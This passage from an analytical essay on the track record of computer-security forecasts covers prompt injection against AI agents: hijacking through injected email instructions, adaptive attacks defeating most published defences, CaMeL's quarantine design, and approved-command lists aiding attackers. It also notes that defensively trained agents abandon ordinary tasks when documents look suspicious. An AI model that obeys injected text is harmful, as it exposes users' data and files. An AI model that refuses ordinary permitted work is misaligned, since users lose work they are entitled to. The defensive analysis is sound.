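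This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence that more attacks make things worse. Three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks, and even the largest, 19 against 11, could be due to chance. For Llama the two collections were almost the same size, so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size. Because the study compared agents trained on two different collections, it also did not show that training makes an agent easier to hijack than no training. The safer conclusion is that the number of attacks a company has trained on is a poor guide to security, much as a count of bug reports means little if most of them describe the same bug.

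The training also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen completed 62 per cent of them before training and between 49 and 61 per cent afterwards. Llama's completion rate fell from 40 per cent to between 15 and 30 per cent. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack, but it also leaves the user's task unfinished.

A method from He and colleagues rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds of attack, and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task hijacked between 0 and 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model, and the agents stayed about as useful as before. This is a good result, since Zorz reports that the researchers picked these tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the researchers tested their own method, as the designers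 of most of the 42 broken defences had done.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A different approach accepts that an attacker may fool the model and tries to make this harmless. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose that a user asks an agent to send a meeting agenda to the address in Ann's latest email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides such a job:

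1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Ann's latest email, get the address from it, send the agenda there.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools and can't change the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't delete anything. The most it can do here is return a wrong address. A rule could then stop the agent from sending a confidential file to an address taken from an email, or require the user's approval first.

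CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents completed 77 per cent of the ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. The drop is modest, but it falls on a particular kind of task. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the planning model would have to read the email to write the program, and the design forbids that.

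CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it assumes the user's own request is safe, although people paste in text they haven't read, and that it does not fully prevent an outsider from working out secrets by watching what the agent does. The software that runs the program uses a form of Python, whose flexibility makes strong guarantees hard to prove. The quarantined model can still return a false summary of a document, and no rule about actions will catch that. Someone also has to write good rules for every tool the agent uses.

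David C favours a simpler limit, under which a model reading text from a stranger has only the powers the user would give that stranger. An agent that reads unsolicited email would then be unable to open private files. The Record reports that the person who proposed one solution admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Meta recommends allowing at most two of these at a time unless a person approves the agent's actions. But in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, who contributes to OWASP's work on AI, said that attacks had already succeeded against agents with only two of the three (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel also described attacks in which a list of approved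 commands had helped the attacker, because the agent could run the commands the attack needed without asking for approval.

None of the large AI companies appears to claim that prompt injection is solved. The boldest wording from respected researchers is probably the title of the CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, but Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in it that they had not fully solved the problem. They did show that designers can prevent many of the worst consequences without making the model itself harder to fool.

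### Why so few incidents?

On 4 August 2026 OWASP published a new list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, according to Coker (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

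OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is probably true of some large companies. In 2025 researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could have let an attacker extract a company's data without any action by its staff. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected. But Fogel also said most organisations were deploying agents faster than they could govern them. If so, there should be plenty of poorly defended agents, and careful teams' work can't explain why attackers haven't exploited those agents.

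Attackers may not have got round to using prompt injection widely. Criminals took about ten years to adopt SQL injection widely, and David C warned that a similar wave of breaches could follow as companies build AI into most of their software. Prompt injection got its name only in 2022, and until recently few agents could do enough to be worth hijacking. Criminals who can still break in through unpatched software also have little reason to learn a new method.

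Some incidents may be recorded under other names. If an injected instruction makes an agent reveal customer data, the victim may report it as a data leak, which OWASP lists separately, at number two. Many victims would also have trouble finding the cause, because that requires a record of everything the agent read.

Practitioners may also overestimate the danger, as many experts did with AI fakes in the 2024 elections. Prompt injection is easy to demonstrate, but making money from it may be hard if agents ask for confirmation before they pay anyone. Cross cites IBM's estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million, but an average doesn't show how many breaches there were.

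These explanations lead to different expectations. If good defences are the reason for the low number of incidents, most incidents should occur in organisations with few defences. If attackers are slow, incidents should increase as agents gain more powers, even where defences stay the same. If victims record incidents under other names, investigators with complete logs should find many more injections than the public databases contain. No public data yet show which explanation is right, but given the history of SQL injection, four years with few incidents are weak evidence of safety.

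None of the following predictions had a deadline. Designers claimed that the 32 image defences tested between 2017 and 2020 would resist attack. Tests showed that attacks could defeat 30 of them, but there is little evidence that such attacks are frequent or have done much harm. For most of the twelve language-model defences tested in 2025, designers claimed that attacks would almost never succeed. Tests showed otherwise, but how often such attacks affect ordinary users, and how much harm they do, is untested. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed in 2025 that CaMeL prevents many injection attacks by design. This has held within the design's stated limits, but its effect on the frequency and harm of attacks is untested because there is no sign that it is widely used.

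In December 2025, David C and OpenAI both predicted that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. A year later, attacks were still possible, though one year is a very short test of "never". That prediction did not depend on attacks being frequent or harmful. David C also warned that a wave of breaches might follow. Such breaches are possible, but OWASP's records did not show them to be frequent by August 2026, and their total harm is unknown. OpenAI also predicted that its defences would reduce the risk. Attacks now succeed less often in its own tests, but it is unknown whether users suffer fewer attacks or less harm.

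## How often the predictions held, and what marked the failures

The eight cases contain 33 predictions, counting the 32 defences for image classifiers as one and the twelve for language models as another. The predictions are of four kinds: attackers will keep winning, a problem is solved or soon will be, mass harm is coming, and a particular defence works. In the table, "partly" means a prediction came true only for some people or to some extent, "open" means nobody can tell yet, and a dash means the forecaster made no claim on that measure.

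| Kind | Prediction | Made (deadline) | Possibility | Frequency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers win | People can solve any cipher (Poe) | 1841 | failed | – | – |
| Attackers win | Ordinary shared computers will stay breakable (Ware, James Anderson, Schell) | 1970–79 | held | held | held |
| Attackers win | A machine could search every DES key (Diffie and Hellman) | 1977 | held | – | – |
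| Attackers win | No program can identify every virus (Cohen) | 1984 | held | – | – |
| Attackers win | Modest attackers can break any large system (Ross Anderson) | 2001 | partly | – | – |
| Attackers win | Fixing flaws may not reduce the supply (Rescorla) | 2004 | failed | open | open |
| Attackers win | Antivirus is dead (Dye) | 2014 | held | failed | open |
| Attackers win | Prompt injection will probably never be fully solved (David C, OpenAI) | 2025 | held | – | – |
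| Attackers win | AI might break public-key encryption (Pimpale) | 2026 | open | open | open |
| Solved | Spam will be solved (Gates) | 2004 (2006) | failed | partly | failed |
| Solved | The worm era is ending (Seltzer) | 2006 | failed | held | failed |
| Solved | Filters have made spam manageable (Grey) | 2006 | – | held | held |
| Solved | Defenders can find every flaw (Mozilla) | 2026 | open | open | open |
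| Solved | AI could give defenders a permanent advantage (Antova) | 2026 (2028) | open | open | open |
| Mass harm | Encryption will blind the police (US officials) | 1997–2014 | failed | partly | failed |
| Mass harm | Worms could seize most vulnerable machines within an hour (Staniford and colleagues) | 2002 | held | failed | partly |
| Mass harm | SQL injection is a great risk to many websites (Graham) | 2007 | held | held | held |
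| Mass harm | Terrorists will probably use a weapon of mass destruction (US commission) | 2008 (2013) | held | failed | failed |
| Mass harm | A "cyber Pearl Harbor" could come (Panetta) | 2012 | held | failed | failed |
| Mass harm | Hacking will be decisive in Ukraine (various) | 2022 (start of the war) | held | held | failed |
| Mass harm | Fakes will flood the 2024 elections (Etzioni) | 2023 (2024) | held | failed | failed |
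| Mass harm | A wave of prompt injection breaches may follow (David C) | 2025 | held | open | open |
| Mass harm | AI-enabled attacks will grow (NCSC) | 2026 | held | held | open |
| Defence works | A verified kernel stops break-ins (James Anderson, Schell) | 1972–79 | held | open | open |
| Defence works | Nobody will ever recover the RSA-129 message (RSA's inventors) | 1977 | failed | held | held |
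| Defence works | StackGuard virtually eliminates buffer overflows (Cowan and colleagues) | 1998 | failed | partly | failed |
| Defence works | Charging strangers will be the main defence against spam (Gates) | 2004 | – | – | – |
| Defence works | Parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection, in programs that use them | 2004 | held | held | held |
| Defence works | 32 defences for image classifiers | 2017–20 | 2 of 32 held | open | open |
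| Defence works | Memory errors in Android will keep falling (Google) | 2022 | – | open | open |
| Defence works | 12 defences for language models | by 2025 | 0 of 12 held | open | open |
| Defence works | CaMeL prevents many prompt injections (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 2025 | held | open | open |
| Defence works | OpenAI's defences will reduce the risk of prompt injection | 2025 | – | open | open |

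Two of the predictions marked with dashes in the table have a clear result when judged by other criteria. Charging for email never became the main defence, and Android's memory errors kept falling. The prediction about parameterised queries would look less accurate if judged across the whole web, where SQL injection still does harm.

### From small counts to cautious rates

A raw percentage is misleading when the numbers are this small. Only one forecast that attackers would keep winning can be scored on harm, and it came true, but nobody should conclude that such forecasts are always right. A formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century gives a more cautious rate:

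cautious rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here *n* is the number of decided predictions and *k* is the number that held. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so one success in one attempt becomes two in three, or 67 per cent. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate. The counts below leave out open predictions, and a prediction that came only partly true counts as a failure.

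| Kind | Possibility | Frequency | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will keep winning | 5 of 8 (60%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 1 (67%) |
| This problem is or will be solved | 0 of 2 (25%) | 2 of 3 (60%) | 1 of 3 (40%) |
| Mass harm will come | 8 of 9 (82%) | 3 of 8 (40%) | 1 of 7 (22%) |
| This defence works (without the AI tests) | 3 of 5 (57%) | 2 of 3 (60%) | 2 of 3 (60%) |
| This defence works (AI tests) | 2 of 44 (7%) | none decided | none decided |

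The clearest pattern is in the warnings of mass harm. Forecasters were nearly always right that someone could carry out the attack, but they rarely predicted the damage correctly. Their damage predictions held in one case out of seven, so the true rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 58 per cent. Still, chance does not easily explain why they were so much more accurate about whether an attack was possible than about how much harm it would do.

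Although all twelve defences failed, some published defences for language models might still survive a strong adaptive attack. If a share *p* of them would, the chance that twelve picked at random would all fail is (1 − p)^12. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is 22 per cent, so the twelve failures rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence. Laplace's formula gives a best guess of 1 in 14, or 7 per cent.

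*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that eight defences for agents also failed. If none of these were among the other twelve, then none of the 20 defences held, and the limit falls to 14 per cent.

### What the arithmetic cannot fix

People tend to remember failed forecasts better than successful ones, which makes forecasters look less accurate than they were. Suppose half of 100 expert forecasts came true, but people remember 40 of the failures and only 10 of the successes. Then 20 per cent of the remembered forecasts held, when the true share was 50 per cent. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many successes and failures people forgot.

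The table above has this problem too. It omits Thomas Rid's forecast that cyberwar would not take place, Maschmeyer and Kostyuk's doubt about hacking in Ukraine, and the 2023 argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. All three were closer to the truth than the alarming forecasts they answered. These omissions suggest that the experts as a group did better than the table implies, though people may remember these sceptics because they were right.

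Researchers also choose which defences to attack. Nasr and colleagues did not sample at random but picked well-known defences that covered a wide range of techniques. If testers prefer defences that look weak, their results make defences in general look weaker than they are. But these defences came from published research, and a commercial product that no outsider has examined could easily be weaker.

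The cases are not independent either. The twelve language-model defences used four general techniques. If defences that share a technique always succeed or fail together, there were only four tests, and four failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 53 per cent. Similar defences share some weaknesses but not all, so the upper limit is probably between 22 and 53 per cent.

### How other forecasts scored

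Purdue professor Gene Spafford and the university's security centre organised a workshop in September 2000, where fifteen specialists, including Whitfield Diffie, made bold predictions about the next decade of computer security. They named ten trends, including billions of always-connected devices, pressure to sell software before it is safe, and a shortage of security skills. In *Who Says You Can't Predict the Future?* (2022), Spafford graded the list as at least 90 per cent right and said that only the trends on regulation and "information pollution" had come a little late.

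The list deserves credit, since less than 6 per cent of the world's population was online in 2000 and some people in the industry dismissed the workshop's report as too pessimistic. Spaf also answers the objection that the trends were obvious by pointing out how different the technology of 2000 was. But none of the ten predictions included a number, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a miss. For example, a lack of security skills was already weakening products in 2000 and would have done so in almost any later year. Graded strictly, the list scores eight out of ten because two trends were late, and several of the others may be impossible to grade.

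Companies that grade their own forecasts can be even more generous. *Reflections On 2020*, by the research firm Forrester, gave an A to the firm's prediction that a local government would seek disaster relief after a ransomware attack. The evidence was that several states had budgeted for help with such attacks or trained people to respond to them, neither of which is a request for disaster relief. The firm's forecast that deepfakes would cost businesses over $250 million got a D, which on its scale means "too early", so almost no forecast can fail outright. Forrester had also predicted that two chief executives would step down over breaches in 2016. It gave itself a B because the head of the Democratic National Committee and Iceland's prime minister had resigned.

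Bugcrowd, a company that pays outsiders to find flaws in its clients' systems, published a prediction for 2025 that began "In 10 years, we'll likely look back on this season as a defining period". Bugcrowd marked the prediction as validated after one year.

Outside graders are harsher than forecasters grading themselves. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions about 2009. By his own count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, 89 of 108 were entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent together. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, two groups of volunteers judged 42 and 30 per cent of the predictions true or weakly true. Generous self-grading does not explain the whole gap, because the volunteers had 172 statements to grade instead of 108, and some may not have known about recent technology. But they found more than a tenth of the statements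 impossible to decide, and a forecaster can easily count those as successes.

Forecasters who grade themselves score lower when their predictions have clear wording and deadlines. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of AI, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them the following year. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Most of the misses were about timing. For example, its 2018 prediction that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China was a miss in 2019 but plainly true by 2022. Counting only full hits, the report scored 48 per cent, which is close to an older result. In 1976 George Wise gathered technology forecasts that were clear enough to judge and sorted them into 18 fields. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the median field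 had 45 per cent right, with a range from 18 per cent for housing to 78 per cent for new materials.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found little in old ones. Many were too vague to judge, few came with a probability, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with, which matters because a forecaster who makes only easy predictions will score well without knowing much. Cautious wording can also make a forecast hard to disprove. CyberScoop quotes David C's warning that it is "very possible" that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated". Even a complete solution next year would not strictly prove this wrong, because it says only "possible" and "may". David C was right to be careful, but a probability would have been easier to check.

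The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions with fixed answers. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock became curious in the 1980s, when respected analysts disagreed about almost everything in the cold war. In his results, published in 2005, the average expert did little better than chance on political questions.

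A later tournament produced similar results for simple rules. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at such questions, made predictions about AI, weapons, disease and climate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored the first 38 questions to be settled. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than one person's. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. This helps explain the record on mass harm, since "no change" would have been more accurate than most of the warnings in the table.

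AI progress was the main exception. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI models later achieved on four tests, and the experts had given 24.6 per cent. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of newer forecasts, including his own, and found the same underestimation. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important problems by October. Only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

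### Do the usual warning signs work?

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often in failed predictions than in successful ones. For this test of six common signs, a prediction counts as a failure if it failed, even partly, on at least one measure, and as a success if it held on at least one and failed on none. Gates's forecast about charging and Google's about Android are judged by the terms they set. Five predictions are left out because their outcomes are still too unsettled: Mozilla's, Antova's, Pimpale's, OpenAI's about its defences, and David C's about a wave of breaches. That leaves 17 failures and 11 successes.

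| Warning sign | Failures with the sign (of 17) | Successes with the sign (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 13 | 11 |
| Tested only against known attacks | 4 | 1 |
| The cure needs everyone to pay or change | 2 | 2 |
| A proof about perfection used as a verdict on practice | 0 | 0 |
| Attackers' motives left out | 5 | 2 |
| The forecaster sells the remedy, or wants money or powers for it | 5 | 4 |

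The lack of a deadline doesn't suggest that a forecast is false. Every successful forecast lacked one, and all four forecasts whose deadlines have passed failed. This is probably because a forecast with a deadline fails if it hasn't come true by then, while one without a deadline can still come true years later. Precise numbers didn't guarantee accuracy either, as Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years showed. Deadlines and numbers are still worth asking for because they make it possible to check a forecast.

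For claims about a defence, the most informative sign of failure is testing only against known attacks. It applies to RSA-129, where the estimate assumed the best method of 1977, to StackGuard, and to most of the broken defences for AI models. For example, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve language-model defences, including one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text and one that marks which text the model should trust. As few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks got past these two, but over 95 per cent did once the attacker adapted. The sign gives a false alarm for CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues also tested on a standard set, but whose protection comes from its structure. It also misses some failures, such as the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, whose designers had tried adaptive attacks but not hard enough.

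A fix that everyone has to adopt may take decades to spread, even if it works perfectly. Gates's two forecasts failed partly for this reason. Parameterised queries and verified kernels also depend on wide adoption, and both worked as promised wherever people used them. The need for wide adoption therefore matters when judging predictions about how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, but it is little help in judging predictions about what is possible. Voluntary pledges are a poor way to speed up adoption. According to Bugcrowd, only 4 per cent of the companies that signed an American pledge to build safer products had shown progress after a year.

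Cohen proved that perfect virus detection is impossible, but he still expected imperfect detectors to be useful. No forecaster in the table took his proof to mean that detectors would fail in practice. Readers of the proof could easily make that mistake, but the record gives no evidence of how often it leads to wrong forecasts.

In the forecasts about fast worms, terrorism, the cyber Pearl Harbor, Ukraine and the election fakes, forecasters considered what attackers could do but paid too little attention to whether they would prefer another method. Leaving out motives doesn't reliably mark a failure, though, because Graham's warning about SQL injection and the NCSC's about AI were also mainly about technical weaknesses, and they came true. A better sign might be whether someone already profits from a smaller version of the attack. Thieves were already selling stolen card numbers when Graham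 spoke, and ransomware gangs were already earning a living when the NCSC gave its warning, but nobody was making money by derailing trains. This idea comes from the same few cases that it explains, so it needs testing on new forecasts.

Knowing a forecaster's interests is almost no help in judging whether a prediction will hold. Gates, Dye, Panetta, who wanted a bill passed, and the officials who wanted access to encrypted phones all had something to gain and were wrong. Schell, who wanted his programme revived, Graham, who ran a security company, and Google also had something to gain, but they were right. Todd's finding that AI company leaders beat the superforecasters is further evidence of this. When a forecaster has something to gain, readers have good reason to look for independent evidence, but little reason to assume the prediction is wrong.

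Some of these classifications are debatable, and reclassifying two or three cases would change most of the comparisons. Only the result on deadlines is lopsided enough to hold after such a change.

### Signs of a lasting defence

Four features are supposed to make a defence last: it removes the flaw by design, it is on by default, one supplier can update it for everyone, and it has survived years of open attack.

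| Defence | By design | On by default | Central updates | Years of open attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | yes | yes | no | yes | no practical break |
| Safer languages in Android | yes | yes | yes | yes | far fewer memory errors |
| Phone sandbox | yes | yes | yes | yes | few viruses, some spyware |
| Windows XP firewall | yes | yes | yes | yes | fast worms faded, later worms did harm |
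| Parameterised queries | yes | late | no | yes | work where used, spread slowly |
| Verified kernel | yes | no | no | yes | works, few users |
| CaMeL | yes | no | no | no | works so far, no sign of wide use |
| SIKE | yes | no | no | four years | broken |
| Spam filters | no | yes | yes | yes | little spam, costly fraud |
| Antivirus software | no | yes | yes | yes | stops common malware only |
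| StackGuard | no | no | no | no | bypassed within two years |
| 44 defences for AI models | mostly no | no | no | no | 42 broken |

Seven of the eight defences designed to make an attack impossible have worked as promised, within their stated limits. The exception is SIKE, because the mathematical problem it relied on turned out to be easy to solve. None of the filters or guards made attacks impossible, but spam filters and antivirus software have protected ordinary users for decades because providers turn them on for everyone and can update them quickly. So a fix by design is the best sign that an attack will stop being possible, and protection that is on by default and updated centrally is the best sign that it will become rare.

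Central updates can cause harm, as the CrowdStrike crash of 2024 showed. None of the four features reliably predicts less harm. Losses from email fraud grew while filters improved, and NotPetya spread long after Windows gained a firewall.

When a defence survives years of open attack, that is reassuring only about the kinds of attack people tried. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training for image classifiers has held up but doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. Adversarial training, like the certified defences, survived partly because the claims made for it were modest.

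### Whether AI makes the old record a poor guide

Nearly everything in the record happened at human speed. Criminals took ten years to adopt SQL injection, and most small systems escaped attention because breaking into them wasn't worth an expert's time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI removes this protection. An AI agent doesn't need to be an expert to be dangerous, because attackers will accept repeated failures if each attempt is cheap.

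Suppose an attack on a small clinic's booking system costs $5,000 of an expert's time, succeeds one time in ten and brings in $10,000 when it succeeds. Each attempt brings in $1,000 on average, for a net loss of $4,000. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $50, the average profit is $950, and every such clinic becomes worth attacking. The clinic's owner might have gone 20 years without an incident and would learn nothing from that about future attacks.

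AI models' hacking abilities are also improving quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC reported in March that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Forecasters have underestimated this progress too. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which compares 421 people's forecasts with the results, the median forecast for a test of hacking competition tasks was 62 per cent, and the best model scored 82 per cent.

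The most serious version of this argument concerns mass harm. Earlier warnings failed partly because few people had both the skill to kill thousands and the wish to do it. If AI supplies the skill, the number of people with the wish matters much more, and the past gives little information about how they would behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

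There are good replies to parts of this. Defenders can use the same models, which Mozilla and OpenAI have shown can find hundreds of flaws. The NCSC also noted, in March and again in November, that AI-driven attacks are fairly easy to detect. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities did not always underestimate its effects. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue, but overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A model that does well on a hacking test brings attackers closer to causing harm, but they still need a target, a way to get paid and a reason to prefer the new method.

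How well each past result still applies depends on what caused it. A parameterised query stops a million injection attempts as reliably as one, and a filter that a patient person can evade will be easier for a fast machine to evade, so those results should hold at any attack speed. Criminals were slow to adopt new attacks because doing so took human effort, so those long delays are already a poor guide. The low rate of mass harm is a moderately reliable guide, because it depended partly on a shortage of skill that AI may reduce and partly on attackers' motives, which may stay the same.
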